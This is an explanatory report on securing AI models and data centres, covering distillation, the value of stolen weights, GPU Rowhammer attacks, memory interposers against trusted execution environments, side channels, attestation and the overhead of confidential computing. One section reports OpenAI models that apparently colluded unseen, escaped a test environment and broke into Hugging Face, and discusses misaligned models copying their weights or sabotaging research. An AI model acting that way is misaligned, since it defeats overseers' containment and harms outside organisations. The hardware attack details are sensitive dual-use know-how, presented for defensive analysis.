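A competitor can copy some of a model's value through ordinary use, without stealing the weights. In distillation, the competitor sends the model large numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. It needs only accounts and money for the queries, and the resulting model may do many of the same tasks well.

Anthropic and OpenAI accuse Chinese rivals of copying their models' abilities cheaply in this way, according to Nasz Dziennik's *USA* (2026), a Polish newspaper report. It adds that the law is less clear on this than on ordinary theft of trade secrets. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, so their claims deserve some caution, but they are also best placed to see the queries.

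Smith and Ingram describe academic work from 2016 on reconstructing a model's structure or weights from its responses, and from 2015 that recovered recognisable faces from a facial recognition system. These early experiments used far smaller models than today's, so they do not show that anyone could rebuild all the weights of a leading model this way.

The UK government includes defences against model extraction through queries among its possible research areas. Thiergart and colleagues go further and list a model's outputs among the things to protect, because someone could use them to distil or reverse engineer the model. That makes sense for a model that a company uses only internally. A company that sells outputs cannot keep them secret, and limiting or blocking suspicious accounts will annoy some honest customers too. Better locks and encryption in the data centre do not help much, because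 the distiller uses the same service as other customers.

### What is a stolen model worth?

Governments have good reason to rank the theft of model weights so high, because the thief keeps the copy permanently and avoids the cost of training.

For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 people from industry, government and civil society which work on AI security mattered most. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging critical AI assets ranked first in importance. Hardware protection for model weights and other sensitive components in use ranked fourth, and a tamper-proof module for weights ranked eighth.

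Three of the authors work for Irregular, which tests security for AI developers, and they disclose that the company could profit from several of the recommendations. The top result, a national deterrence strategy, is less suspect than some of the others because a small company probably couldn't sell one. The participants ranked where work would be valuable, not how likely each attack is.

Most thieves would gain less from stealing a model than it cost to train, because they can already download a capable one for free. In his October speech, Narayan cited the open availability of increasingly capable models to argue that no country can isolate itself from AI's risks. If a free model does nearly everything a thief wants, a stolen one is worth only what it can do beyond that.

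That difference also shrinks with time. If free models trail the best private model by nine months, and a thief needs three months to get the stolen weights running, the theft gives the thief a six-month lead. Whether that is worth the risk depends on what the thief can do in six months, and very little on what the model cost to train.

A thief who steals a model's weights also needs enough accelerators to run the model, and software to make them work together. The weights don't explain how to build the next model. A rival developer might prefer research notes and training software, which Thiergart and colleagues also count as critical assets, or designs like those Ding took.

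Thiergart and colleagues also give the best reply to this scepticism in their draft. They expect the value of leading models to come increasingly from automated research inside the company, more than from selling access to customers. A developer may keep such a model to itself, leaving the public without a free equivalent. Six months with a stolen copy could then help a rival build a better successor. A stolen model that is good at finding software flaws would also stay useful to an attacker until defenders fixed those flaws, which often takes years on neglected systems.

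The official ranking looks right for the few unreleased models that are well ahead of anything public, but too high for a commercial model only slightly better than a free one. The operator of that model should probably worry more about its customers' data and staying online.

### When the attacker is an AI agent

An AI agent can attack a computer system even if nobody wants it to, as in the 2026 intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal.

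O'Malley describes another case, based on a talk that two OpenAI employees gave at the DEF CON security conference. Testers at OpenAI gave a model a security puzzle but mistakenly left it without access to some of the documents it needed. Over a couple of months, this model and others at the company began working together without any human knowing. They got out of the test environment onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to solve the puzzle. O'Malley is retelling other people's account of a complicated event, so the finer details may be wrong, but OpenAI had little reason to invent such an embarrassing story.

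OpenAI's own security failed first, because the models had to defeat its containment before they could reach anyone else. Hugging Face also supplies many AI developers, so a malicious intruder there could in principle replace model files that other companies download. The OpenAI models, however, seem to have been searching for the answer to a test.

Thiergart and colleagues classify a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, as a kind of insider. It might sabotage research or copy its own weights out of the data centre. Their first draft contains no defences designed specifically for this threat, but they say that defences against states would provide much of the protection needed. This is plausible for measures such as cutting a network off from the internet, but less convincing when an agent already has permission to write code and start jobs, because its harmful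 actions may look much like the work its owner asked for.

The prospect of prosecution or sanctions may make a person or a government hesitate, but it would have made no difference in the OpenAI test. The national deterrence strategy at the top of the specialists' list therefore does not address this threat. Gekker and colleagues include a more suitable item, which is to work out how advanced AI systems could attack the infrastructure that hosts them. It ranked fifth for cost-effectiveness but outside the top ten for importance. Permission rules for agents ranked third for importance.

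The UK government's wording also has a gap here. It refers to the actions of "deployed" agents, but the models that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested.

### What the official documents leave out

The British call for information appeared a month before the Gulf strikes and the American AI Action Plan in July 2025, so both predate most of the events of 2026. The table compares the two documents.

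| Asset | Likely attackers | Consequence | UK government's call for information | US AI Action Plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | States, criminals, insiders | A permanent copy in someone else's hands | Names theft of weights | Covers AI developers' work in general; names cyber attackers and insiders |
| Chip designs and research | Employees, rival companies, states | A competitor catches up sooner | Does not name them | Covers them in general; names insiders |
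| Users' data | Criminals, states | Loss of secrets or privacy | Names it | Wants high-security sites for military and intelligence use |
| The model's behaviour | Intruders, malicious suppliers | Wrong or harmful answers | Names attempts to modify it | Names data poisoning |
| Servers, firmware and software from suppliers | States, criminals | Hidden access to many sites at once | No supplier attack on its list; seeks better checks on hardware and software | Names equipment from foreign adversaries |
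| Buildings, power and cooling | Hostile states, saboteurs | Outages, destroyed equipment, lost data | Names disruption of service, but not physical attack, power or cooling | Names foreign equipment in the energy system, but not air strikes |
| Abilities revealed in answers | Rivals with ordinary accounts | A cheap imitation | Names extraction as a research area | Does not name distillation |
| The host's systems and security controls | AI agents | Break-ins at the host or at outside organisations | Names deployed agents | Does not name agents as attackers of their host |

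## How can the chips themselves be attacked?

Some attacks on a chip require only permission to run a program on it, while others require a few minutes of physical access to the server. Most of the public evidence comes from university researchers, who test the attacks on machines they own or rent and warn the manufacturer before publishing. Manufacturers have fixed some of the flaws, but they don't address many physical attacks because they never claimed their products would stop them.

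### Flipping bits in memory

Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge, in cells packed tightly into rows. The charge leaks away, so the memory has to refresh every row many times a second. A program that reads one row often enough between refreshes can disturb the rows beside it and flip some of their bits from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Security researchers call this Rowhammer and have used it against ordinary processors for more than a decade. The attacker never accesses the victim's data directly, so rules about who may read or write it don't prevent the attack.

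*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) describes the first such attack on a stand-alone GPU. The target was Nvidia's A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out. An attacker needs only ordinary permission to run programs on a card that another customer is using in alternating time slices. The researchers tested a small part of the card's memory and found just eight bits they could flip.

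Lin and colleagues flipped single bits in five older image recognition models, and the accuracy of the best one fell from 80% to less than 0.1%. Fifty attempts on one model took about half an hour, but on average eight were enough to destroy nearly all of its accuracy. They give no price for the attack, which requires time on the card but no other equipment.

Nvidia replied that the risk varies with the memory device, the platform and its settings, according to The Hacker News (2025). It advised worried owners to turn on error correction, which repairs single flipped bits and would have stopped this attack. In the researchers' tests, error correction slowed AI programs by 3% to 10% and used about 6.5% of the memory, so owners have a reason to leave it off.

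### What one bit does to a weight

The damage depends on which bit flips. The models in the experiment stored each weight in 16 bits: one for the sign, five for the exponent and ten for the fraction. The size of the weight is 2^(E − 15) × (1 + F/1024), where E is the exponent and F is the fraction, both read as whole numbers. The table shows what happens to a weight of 0.5.

| Change | Sign | Exponent | Fraction | Value |
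|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 01110 | 0000000000 | 0.5 |
| Lowest fraction bit flips | 0 | 01110 | 0000000001 | about 0.5005 |
| Highest exponent bit flips | 0 | 11110 | 0000000000 | 32,768 |

In the original number, E is 14, which gives 2^−1, or 0.5. Flipping the highest exponent bit adds 16 to E, which gives 2^15 and makes the weight 65,536 times too large. A neural network multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds up the products, and one product of that size dominates the sum. Most weights are smaller than 2, so their highest exponent bit is 0 and flipping it to 1 would do similar damage. When Lin and colleagues flipped bits in the fraction instead, accuracy hardly changed.

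Many language models use a different 16-bit format with eight exponent bits. The same flip there would turn 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10^38.

If a model stopped working, its operator would soon notice and could reload it from disk. A subtler change could go unnoticed for longer. The model file's digital fingerprint would still match, because only the copy in the accelerator's memory would have changed.

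### Getting past error correction

An attacker can do more damage than spoiling a model. A GPU keeps page tables, which record the parts of memory each program may use, in the same memory as everything else. *GPUBreach* (2026) describes an attack that flips bits in these tables to read and write data elsewhere on the card, then takes control of the server's main processor. The attack worked even with the IOMMU switched on, the hardware that limits which parts of main memory a device can reach, but error correction stopped it.

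That defence held until August 2026, when *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reported a much stronger attack on four Nvidia workstation cards. On the A6000, with error correction off, the researchers counted about 114,000 bit flips per gigabyte, against 16 per gigabyte in the 2025 experiment. Nvidia's error correction appears to work on blocks of 16 bytes. It can repair one wrong bit in a block and detect two, but three can cause it to change the block to another wrong value without any warning. With so many flips, several sometimes land in the same block. Across the four cards, the researchers found 387 double flips and two triple flips.

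They then attacked an A6000 with error correction on. About once an hour they caused an error that the card could not repair, which stopped every program on the card until someone reset it. After about four days of preparation, they also gained full control of the host computer in less than two minutes. The rare silent errors let them do this even with the IOMMU on, but the more common detected errors worked only with it off. A dishonest owner could profit from the attack, because within 18 hours the card met Nvidia's conditions for a warranty replacement.

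Nvidia now advises owners to combine error correction with the IOMMU, watch for unusual errors and review how customers share cards, according to OSG (2026), a research computing network that passed on the guidance. A driver update alone does not fully solve the problem, and The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) reports that the researchers see no complete fix without new hardware. Administrators can watch for a sudden rise in corrected errors, although Lin and colleagues found that the error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand.

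None of the four cards is the kind developers use to train leading models. Those accelerators use high-bandwidth memory, and the researchers found no bit flips in the ones they tested. This is only partly reassuring, because the A6000 also looked fairly robust when the 2025 team found only eight weak bits in it. Server accelerators rely on error correction of similar strength, so they would be vulnerable if someone learned to flip three bits in one block.

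For now, the risk is greatest for customers who share rented workstation cards and for companies that run untrusted code, possibly including an AI agent's, on such cards.

### Reading the links

While a model runs, data moves constantly between a server's main processor and its accelerators over a link called PCIe. Older systems sent much of this data unprotected. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024), a survey, warned that someone with specialised hardware could inject false messages into the link. Many of the protected systems researchers had built also left data in the GPU's memory readable. An attacker can sometimes spy on the link using only software. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) points out that, unless Nvidia's confidential mode is on, a malicious hypervisor, the program that divides one server among several customers, can read the transfers.

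Nvidia has since closed much of this gap. In confidential mode, its Blackwell accelerators encrypt both PCIe and NVLink traffic, so someone who taps either link gets only scrambled data, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). But the mode relies on a protected main processor, and in 2025 researchers found cheap ways to attack the memory of such processors.

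### A small board under the memory

Server processors from Intel and AMD can run a program in a trusted execution environment (TEE), which encrypts the program's memory so that even the machine's operator should not be able to read it. Two groups of university researchers bypassed this protection with an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot.

In one of these attacks, WireTap, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University recorded the encrypted traffic without changing it. In the other, Battering RAM, researchers from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham redirected memory addresses. Intel (2025) acknowledges that this let the researchers read and write memory that its SGX technology was supposed to protect. The Battering RAM device cost less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven. Both attacks worked on servers with DDR4, an older type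 of memory.

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extended WireTap to DDR5, the newer memory in recent servers. The researchers built their interposer for under $1,000 with second-hand equipment, tweezers and a simple soldering iron. Earlier researchers had put the cost of such a set-up at about $170,000. The attacker also needs control of the server's operating system. A post on an Ethereum research forum, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, puts the time at about 15 minutes.

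The researchers exploited the fact that encrypting the same data in the same place always produces the same scrambled text. An attacker can work out which scrambled text stands for which value, and then recognise that value when the processor uses it again, without breaking the encryption itself.

In this way they recovered a key that an Intel server uses for attestation, the signed evidence that a machine is running an approved configuration. The key let them produce valid-looking evidence for a machine with no protection. They also presented an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own, which let them pass Nvidia's check while running AI programs without protection, and they didn't need to attack the accelerator to do it. A customer who relied on that check would have sent confidential data to an unprotected machine.

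Intel and AMD declined to treat this as a flaw in their products. Intel repeated in its security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD gave the same reason for not planning a fix in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), and had responded similarly to Battering RAM in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*.

Intel has indicated that it cannot change the encryption on existing processors with a software update, according to Chuang and colleagues, and SecurityWeek reports that updates cannot fix Battering RAM either. Intel urged customers to protect their machines physically and pointed to an extra encryption feature on some of its processors.

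### Secrets from side channels

A side channel is a physical or timing trace, such as power use, from which someone can infer a secret without reading it. For example, a program that looks up each word of a user's question in a table reads a different part of memory for each word. Encryption hides the memory's contents, but an observer may still see which part the program reads.

SNPeek, an open-source toolkit, records such traces from protected virtual machines on AMD servers and uses statistics and machine learning to estimate how much they reveal. The attacker needs no special equipment, only control of the hypervisor, which a cloud operator already has. In its reply, also titled *SNPeek*, AMD classes all the techniques as known, documented and out of scope, but points to two protective features in its newer Zen 5 processors.

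Researchers built a similar tool, TDXRay, for Intel's protected virtual machines. In a document also titled *TDXRay*, AMD says the work reveals no new weakness in its own products and recommends constant-time programming, in which a program behaves the same way whatever the secret is. That is good advice against this kind of observer, but Chuang and colleagues used their interposer to extract signing keys from constant-time code on an AMD server.

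SNPeek and TDXRay both target main processors. Lin and colleagues cite earlier research in which side channels on GPUs leaked information such as model parameters. But no published experiment seems to have recovered a leading model's weights from the power use or electromagnetic emissions of a data centre accelerator. Some work on protections leaves out such attacks. *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (Xuan, Xuan and colleagues, 2026), for example, excludes power and electromagnetic measurements from the attacks it considers.

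An attacker would probably use a side channel to steal an encryption key rather than the model's weights. A typical key has 256 bits, while a model with a trillion one-byte weights has 8 trillion bits, far too many to collect through a faint and noisy signal. If the key unlocks the stored weights, the attacker doesn't need to collect them through the side channel.

### Firmware inside the processor

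Main processors contain smaller processors with their own firmware. One of these in AMD's server chips, the AMD Security Processor, manages the keys for protected virtual machines. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* acknowledges that academic researchers reported problems that could let someone with physical access run their own code on the Security Processor. AMD does not estimate what the attack would cost. A successful attacker would control the component meant to protect customers from everyone else, including the server's operator.

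AMD considered this attack out of scope too, but released fixes for several generations of server processors in December 2025. AMD probably responded differently because it can send out new firmware but cannot rewire a memory encryption circuit already in a customer's server. Manufacturers may therefore sometimes fix attacks they call out of scope, even though they have not promised to.

### Why manufacturers leave out physical attacks

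Confidential computing uses trusted execution environments (TEEs) to protect data during processing. Its threat models, which define the attacks a product should resist, have always excluded physical attacks, according to Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025). This exclusion is mainly a choice about performance and about who guards the machine.

Intel's earlier protection for personal computers avoided the repeating scrambled text, but covered only 512 megabytes of memory. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel gave up that advantage on servers to protect up to a terabyte. A processor can avoid the repetition by mixing into the encryption a number that changes with every write. To catch tampering, it also has to store a short code with each block of data and check it. Xuan and colleagues show that this extra information takes time and adds memory traffic, a serious drawback for AI chips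 that already use much of their capacity to move data. Their design reduces this overhead, but they tested it in simulation rather than on a finished chip.

Manufacturers also expect someone else to provide physical security. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes confidential computing services as essentially joint products, in which the hardware vendor supplies the encryption and the cloud operator keeps unauthorized people away from the servers. This arrangement makes sense for a bank that rents machines from a large cloud company and mainly fears hackers or the company's other customers.

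A trusted execution environment (TEE) works badly for a customer who doesn't trust the operator, even though that distrust is a common reason to use one. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, explains that TEEs separate the company that runs a chip from the company that secures it and the customer who controls the data. They are supposed to keep a cloud provider from seeing what it is processing. Yet the provider's staff can open the server and control its operating system, which is all the access that the attack in *TEE.fail* requires.

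A government has the same problem if it distrusts the data centre's own technicians or the host country. If an American developer runs its best model in a foreign data centre, the host government could order the operator to cooperate. The operator could then announce an hour of maintenance, fit the interposer and put the server back into service. The data centre's guards would let the attackers in, and the manufacturer never promised to prevent this kind of attack.

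Nvidia's accelerators share the weakness. In Blackwell, memory isolation and code checking depend on the main processor's TEE, according to Thiergart and colleagues, so someone who defeats that processor also undermines protection on the accelerator. In their draft standard, they call for accelerators that can block access from the rest of the server, with physical protection for the parts where data is unencrypted. They warn that such features take years to develop, so buyers have to ask for them while the chip is still being designed.

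Some blockchain companies have responded to *TEE.fail* by checking that a processor is in a known cloud data centre before they trust it. This keeps out a hobbyist with a server at home, but it doesn't stop a dishonest data centre operator, whose servers would pass the check.

### Altered chips and alleged back doors

An attacker could also alter a chip before anyone buys it. An employee of the design company, or of a firm that supplies it with ready-made circuits, could add something to the plans. At the factory, someone could change the patterns used to print those plans onto silicon. Engineers call a malicious addition a hardware trojan. It might do nothing until it receives a rare sequence of data, and then switch off a memory check or leak a key.

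There appears to be no published experiment or confirmed case of this attack on a commercial data centre accelerator, so its cost is unknown and manufacturers have had no specific finding to respond to. As with other hardware tampering, a state is the most plausible attacker.

Rowhammer is a demonstrated flaw. Its discoverers published their method, other teams built on it, and Nvidia confirmed the original problem. None of this suggests that Nvidia created the flaw deliberately. Anyone who alleges a back door has to show a working mechanism and evidence that someone put it there on purpose. Intent is hard to prove because a clever designer would make a back door look like an ordinary mistake. Chinese officials have said they suspect back doors in Nvidia's chips, but they do not appear to have published such evidence, and Nvidia denies the claim.

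A buyer can find counterfeit parts or an added component, such as an interposer, by X-raying a finished chip and looking closely at the circuit board. Thiergart and colleagues want AI developers to test for counterfeits and signs of tampering. These checks would probably miss a few extra circuits inside a chip that looks genuine.

Electrical tests show whether the chip works correctly on the inputs that testers try, but testers cannot try every input. If a trojan is triggered by one particular 64-bit number, there are about 18 billion billion possibilities. Trying them all at a billion per second would take 585 years.

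A laboratory can instead strip the chip layer by layer, photograph it under an electron microscope and compare the pictures with the plans. This can reveal circuits that the factory added, but not a trojan that was already in the plans. It requires the manufacturer's confidential plans, and it is an enormous job on a leading accelerator, which has tens of billions of transistors or more.

The inspection also destroys the chip, so a buyer can only examine a sample. Suppose a saboteur has altered one in every 1,000 accelerators, and the buyer inspects 100 accelerators that cost $30,000 each. The buyer spends $3 million and has a less than 10% chance of examining even one altered chip.

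## Which technical protections are being developed?

Looking inside a chip can rarely prove that no one has tampered with it, so engineers put most of their effort into checking what a machine runs and limiting what an intruder could steal. The UK government's call for information lists eight areas of this work that its research programme may explore. The table shows roughly how developed each area was by December 2026.

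| Research area | State of development | Can operators add it to existing machines? | Who has to change a product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-domain solutions, which pass only checked data between networks | In use in defence; a research aim for AI traffic | Yes, at the edge of the network | Makers of these devices, AI developers |
| Trusted computing: secure boot and attestation | In use, but rarely for the whole system | Only if the machine has a root of trust | Chip and server makers, cloud companies |
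| Controls on copying weights | Parts on sale | Yes, where attestation works | AI developers, cloud companies |
| Confidential computing | On sale for running models | Not on older accelerators | Processor and accelerator makers, writers of AI software |
| Advanced cryptography, such as computing on encrypted data | Prototypes with small models | Yes, but very slowly | AI developers, makers of specialised chips |
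| Monitoring of the links between accelerators | Research aim | Partly | Accelerator and network makers |
| Telemetry, the data machines send about their own operation | In use piecemeal | Mostly | Accelerator makers, operators |
| Defences against learning a model from its answers | In use, with limited effect | Yes, in software | AI developers |

### One protected start-up

An AI developer might rent a server with an Nvidia H100 accelerator and store its model's weights there in encrypted form. The server needs a key to decrypt them, and whether it receives one depends on the start-up sequence. Nvidia publishes few details of what happens inside the chip during that sequence. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked out much of it by intercepting messages between the chip and Nvidia's driver and by reading the company's patents.

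The accelerator starts from its root of trust, a small processor whose first instructions Nvidia fixed in the silicon. These instructions check Nvidia's digital signature on the processor's firmware before running it. On some boards, a separate security chip also checks this firmware. The small processor then checks the firmware of a larger control processor, which starts the rest of the accelerator.

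Secure boot stops an intruder who has taken over a server's management controller from loading firmware that Nvidia has not signed onto the accelerator. It does not protect against flaws in firmware that Nvidia has signed, and a thief with Nvidia's signing key could make firmware that the accelerators would accept.

The server goes through a similar start-up and also keeps a record of it. Before each stage starts the next one, it computes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of that next stage and adds it to a protected register:

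new value = hash(old value, hash of the next stage)

In measured boot, a server records hashes of the software it starts. An intruder can add entries to this record but cannot remove one, because that would require running the hash function backwards. This stops an intruder from hiding a change made before start-up. But measured boot does not block programs, so the server will still run a malicious operating system and record its hash. The record also describes the software only as it was when it started, so the hashes stay the same if someone later breaks in through a bug.

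Next, the driver and the accelerator establish a shared secret, from which they derive 44 keys for different kinds of traffic. The accelerator also blocks the server's operator from most of its control registers. When Gu and colleagues scanned an H100, about 8% of the locations they tried returned a value in normal mode, compared with 0.02%, or 1,042 locations, in confidential mode. Nvidia has not published what those locations do.

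The accelerator then has to prove its identity. At the factory, Nvidia burns a unique secret into each chip. The chip combines this secret with hashes of its firmware to make a signing key, which it uses to sign a report containing 64 measurements. Verifier software traces the signature back to Nvidia and checks with the company whether it has revoked any of the certificates involved. This stops a program from posing as a genuine accelerator, but it does not prove which server the accelerator is in, so *TEE.fail* could pass off a report from a different computer.

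The verifier also downloads Nvidia's signed list of approved values and compares them with the report. If any value doesn't match, the accelerator fails the check. This catches altered or unapproved firmware, but an approved version may still contain an undiscovered flaw. Nvidia's list covers only Nvidia's components, so the developer needs a second list for the operating system and the program that runs the model.

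*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the AI developer Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular), describes key servers that release the key for decrypting model weights only to an environment whose attestation matches a list of approved values. A thief who copies the encrypted file from storage then has nothing usable. But the key server itself becomes a target, because anyone who can edit the list can approve a malicious program. Once the environment has the key, the security of the weights depends on the approved software. If that software includes a debugging tool that writes memory to disk, anyone who uses the tool can obtain the decrypted weights.

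All of these steps are available today, but operators can leave some of them out. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports tests of a confidential server on Google Cloud with Secure Boot switched off. The tests measured speed, and the paper makes no claims about security, but a customer could easily end up with the same setting.

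The UK government wants attestation to cover model weights and the components of AI agents as well as hardware and software. Weights are fairly easy to include because a file has a fixed hash. Agents are harder because they may read new instructions or pick up new tools while they work, so a hash taken at start-up would provide little evidence of what they do later. Officials are also interested in formal methods, which use mathematical proof to show that code does what its designers specified.

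### Locking weights to approved machines

The UK government lists controls on copying model weights under digital rights management, a term from the film and music industries. Those industries struggled to prevent copying because they had to send keys to millions of players in customers' homes. An AI developer has an easier job because it needs to unlock its model only on servers it has chosen.

A developer can build basic protection for model weights from existing commercial products. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes how to encrypt and sign the weights before distributing them, so that they can be used only in an environment that has passed attestation.

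This protects only the copies that go through the system. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an insecure backup may defeat it. For models with dangerous capabilities, they suggest the owner may want to isolate the weights from the start of training, so that even its own staff cannot open them directly. That would change how researchers work, because they often need the weights to adjust or study a model.

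An attacker could also misuse approved software. Thiergart and colleagues point out that current accelerators cannot stop someone from combining permitted operations to copy data out. One remedy they suggest is to merge the many small programs that run on an accelerator into larger ones, then verify that these cannot leak data, alone or together. Developers could do this without the chip maker's help, but it might make their software more complicated.

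### Confidential computing on current accelerators

Nvidia's confidential mode works only with a protected virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor. A program in that virtual machine encrypts its data and puts it in a shared staging area in ordinary memory. The accelerator fetches the data, decrypts it and keeps it in a protected part of its own memory.

Data in the memory inside the chip package is readable, but a hardware firewall blocks the rest of the server from accessing it. To get around the firewall, an attacker could open the package and probe the memory. Nvidia's threat model excludes this attack, and Gu and colleagues think it has a high chance of ruining the chip.

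Gu and colleagues found smaller leaks in the traffic between processor and accelerator. The driver encrypts the contents of its commands but leaves most of the accompanying labels readable. Someone who controls the server could follow the progress of commands and perhaps reorder, repeat or drop some of them. They could also roughly infer the size of a large transfer from how long it takes. The researchers reported the problems to Nvidia and recommended encrypting the labels too. None of these leaks exposes the weights, but the researchers could not tell whether the closed part of Nvidia's software is safe.

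Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a stricter design in which only the accelerator can obtain the key. The main processor passes along data it cannot decrypt, so an attacker who broke the main processor's protection would find no readable weights there. Thiergart and colleagues cite Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, as a promising example. Accelerator makers would have to build such a design into new chips.

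Companies already sell services based on the current design, such as Model Vault Encrypted from the AI developer Cohere. According to Cohere's *Security Model*, the customer's computer encrypts each prompt with a key that comes from inside the protected environment, so neither Cohere's staff nor the cloud provider can read the prompts. Cohere acknowledges that side channels and deep physical attacks remain a risk, that outsiders can still observe the timing and size of messages, and that the operator can switch the service off.

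Cohere built this mainly to protect customers' text. Commercial demand is also for this kind of protection. Gekker and colleagues report that customers in regulated industries often want assurance that the AI provider's staff cannot see their data. They also describe joint projects between Microsoft and OpenAI and between Amazon and Anthropic to bring confidential computing to large-scale services. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* lists the security of the company's model weights as one of two main reasons for its research.

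Even so, Gekker and colleagues describe a substantial gap between demonstrations and production systems. Most projects protect finished models while they answer questions. Training has received less attention, though it involves the same weights as well as unfinished versions and research secrets.

### What the protection costs

In published tests, output fell by anywhere from almost nothing to more than half, depending on the software and the workload. Wang and colleagues tested a single H100. Yin and Wang used the newer B300 in *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* reports tests on up to eight B200s. Speeds in the table are in tokens (word fragments) per second, except for training.

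| Hardware | Model and workload | Unprotected | Confidential | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 | Mistral-7B, 10 requests a second | 1,459 | 1,239 | 15% less output |
| One H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 5 requests a second | 994 | 820 | 17% less output |
| One B300 | Qwen3.6-27B, 128 requests at once, default settings | 4,522 | 3,550 | 21% less output |
| One B300 | The same, with one scheduling option off in confidential mode | 4,522 | 4,104 | 9% less output |
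| Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 32 requests at once, answers of 2,048 tokens | 2,586 | 2,493 | 4% less output |
| Eight B200s | The same, answers of 256 tokens | 1,701 | 1,456 | 14% less output |
| Eight B200s | Training a 41-billion-parameter model with 16-bit numbers | 13.95 seconds a step | 15.8 seconds a step | 13% more time |
| Eight B200s | The same, with 8-bit numbers | 14.5 seconds a step | 18.0 seconds a step | 24% more time |

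Wang and colleagues give larger percentages for the H100, 17.7% and 21.1%, because they divide the difference by the slower speed. Users also waited 22% to 28% longer for the first token of an answer. For similar servers, Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15% to 25% more capacity as a starting point. An operator with 1,000 H100s and a 15% loss would need about 176 more to restore the original output.

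Confidential mode hardly slows the accelerator's arithmetic, but it does slow data transfers. Yin and Wang found that a B300 in confidential mode multiplied matrices at 99.8% of its normal speed, while large transfers from the main processor fell from 55 to 11 gigabytes a second. Transfers are slower because each one must be encrypted in a staging area, where most have to queue.

A program that runs a model normally copies the latest tokens back to the main processor while the accelerator starts on the next ones. In confidential mode, the copy blocks the program and the accelerator sits idle. Yin and Wang recovered 57% of the lost speed by turning off this overlap. Loading a model was slow for much the same reason. They cut the loading time for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B from 287 seconds to about eight by moving the data through several channels at once, which helps operators restart a service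 faster after a failure.

The B200 tests support the same conclusion. With standard software, one accelerator running Qwen3-8B lost 34% to 39% of its output. With patched software, the loss in most tests was around 1% or less. The patched tests used a model about nine times larger, which takes longer over each step, so a fixed delay reduces its output by a smaller percentage. But the patch also brought the time per token back to almost normal on a single accelerator, so most of the improvement probably comes from the patch.

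The B300 and B200 tests come from Phala and Confidential.ai, two companies with a commercial interest in confidential computing. Yin and Wang ran most of the B300 tests only once because their time on the machine was limited. Both teams' results are still believable, since both published unflattering figures and explained them in similar ways. An operator who installs today's standard software should expect losses nearer 20% than 1% until the makers of programs such as vLLM and SGLang adopt the fixes.

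All of these tests ran within a single server. Training a leading model takes thousands of accelerators in many servers, and the B200 study notes that confidential mode blocks the direct route between accelerators in different servers. Data therefore has to pass through the main processor at each end, and neither team measured the effect on performance. A new standard called TDISP would let accelerators and network cards join the protected environment directly, but processor, accelerator and network card makers all need to support it, and that support is not yet available on these systems.

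### Encrypting an accelerator's memory

Some researchers want accelerators to encrypt the data in their memory as well, without the repeating scrambled text that the *TEE.fail* researchers exploited. The chip combines each block with a pad, a string of random-looking bits that it makes from a key:

scrambled block = block XOR pad

pad = AES(key, memory address, version number)

XOR flips each bit of the block where the pad has a 1. The version number goes up with every write, so the pad changes too. The codes that reveal tampering also take up bandwidth: an eight-byte code for every 64 bytes of data adds 12.5% to memory traffic.

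Xuan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SeDA*, designed a method with less overhead. A neural network reads its memory in an order that engineers know in advance, so the chip can combine the codes for a whole layer into one. In a simulation of Google's first TPU, an early server accelerator, a scheme modelled on Intel's SGX slowed 13 AI models by 22% on average, while SeDA slowed them by less than 1%. Xuan and colleagues reported in 2026 that, also in simulation, an extended version was 12.3% faster and 87.6% more energy-efficient than earlier schemes.

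These figures may not apply to a modern accelerator. The simulated chip moved 20 gigabytes a second to and from memory, while Yin and Wang measured about 3,000 on a B300. The tests also included old models such as AlexNet, an image recogniser from 2012.

SeDA's method of saving circuitry by making several pads from one looks unsafe too. It combines the original pad with the intermediate keys that AES derives from the main key. Someone who knows the data in two neighbouring pieces of a block can calculate the XOR of two of these intermediate keys. This appears to be enough to recover the main key, because AES derives each intermediate key from the previous one in simple steps. A chip maker could keep the layer-wide codes and drop this shortcut, but the chip would need more encryption circuits. Either way, the protection has to be built into new chips and can't be added to accelerators already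 in data centres.

### Encrypting and watching the links

Encrypting NVLink traffic moderately slows the Blackwell accelerators that support it. In the B200 tests, encryption cut the bandwidth between four accelerators by 11% to 18%. It also raised the delay for a short message from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds, which matters most for models that constantly pass small pieces of work between chips. Operators can reduce the slowdown by spreading a model over fewer accelerators. On four B200s, MiniMax-M2.7 lost only 1.5% of its performance to encryption and still produced 94% as much as on eight.

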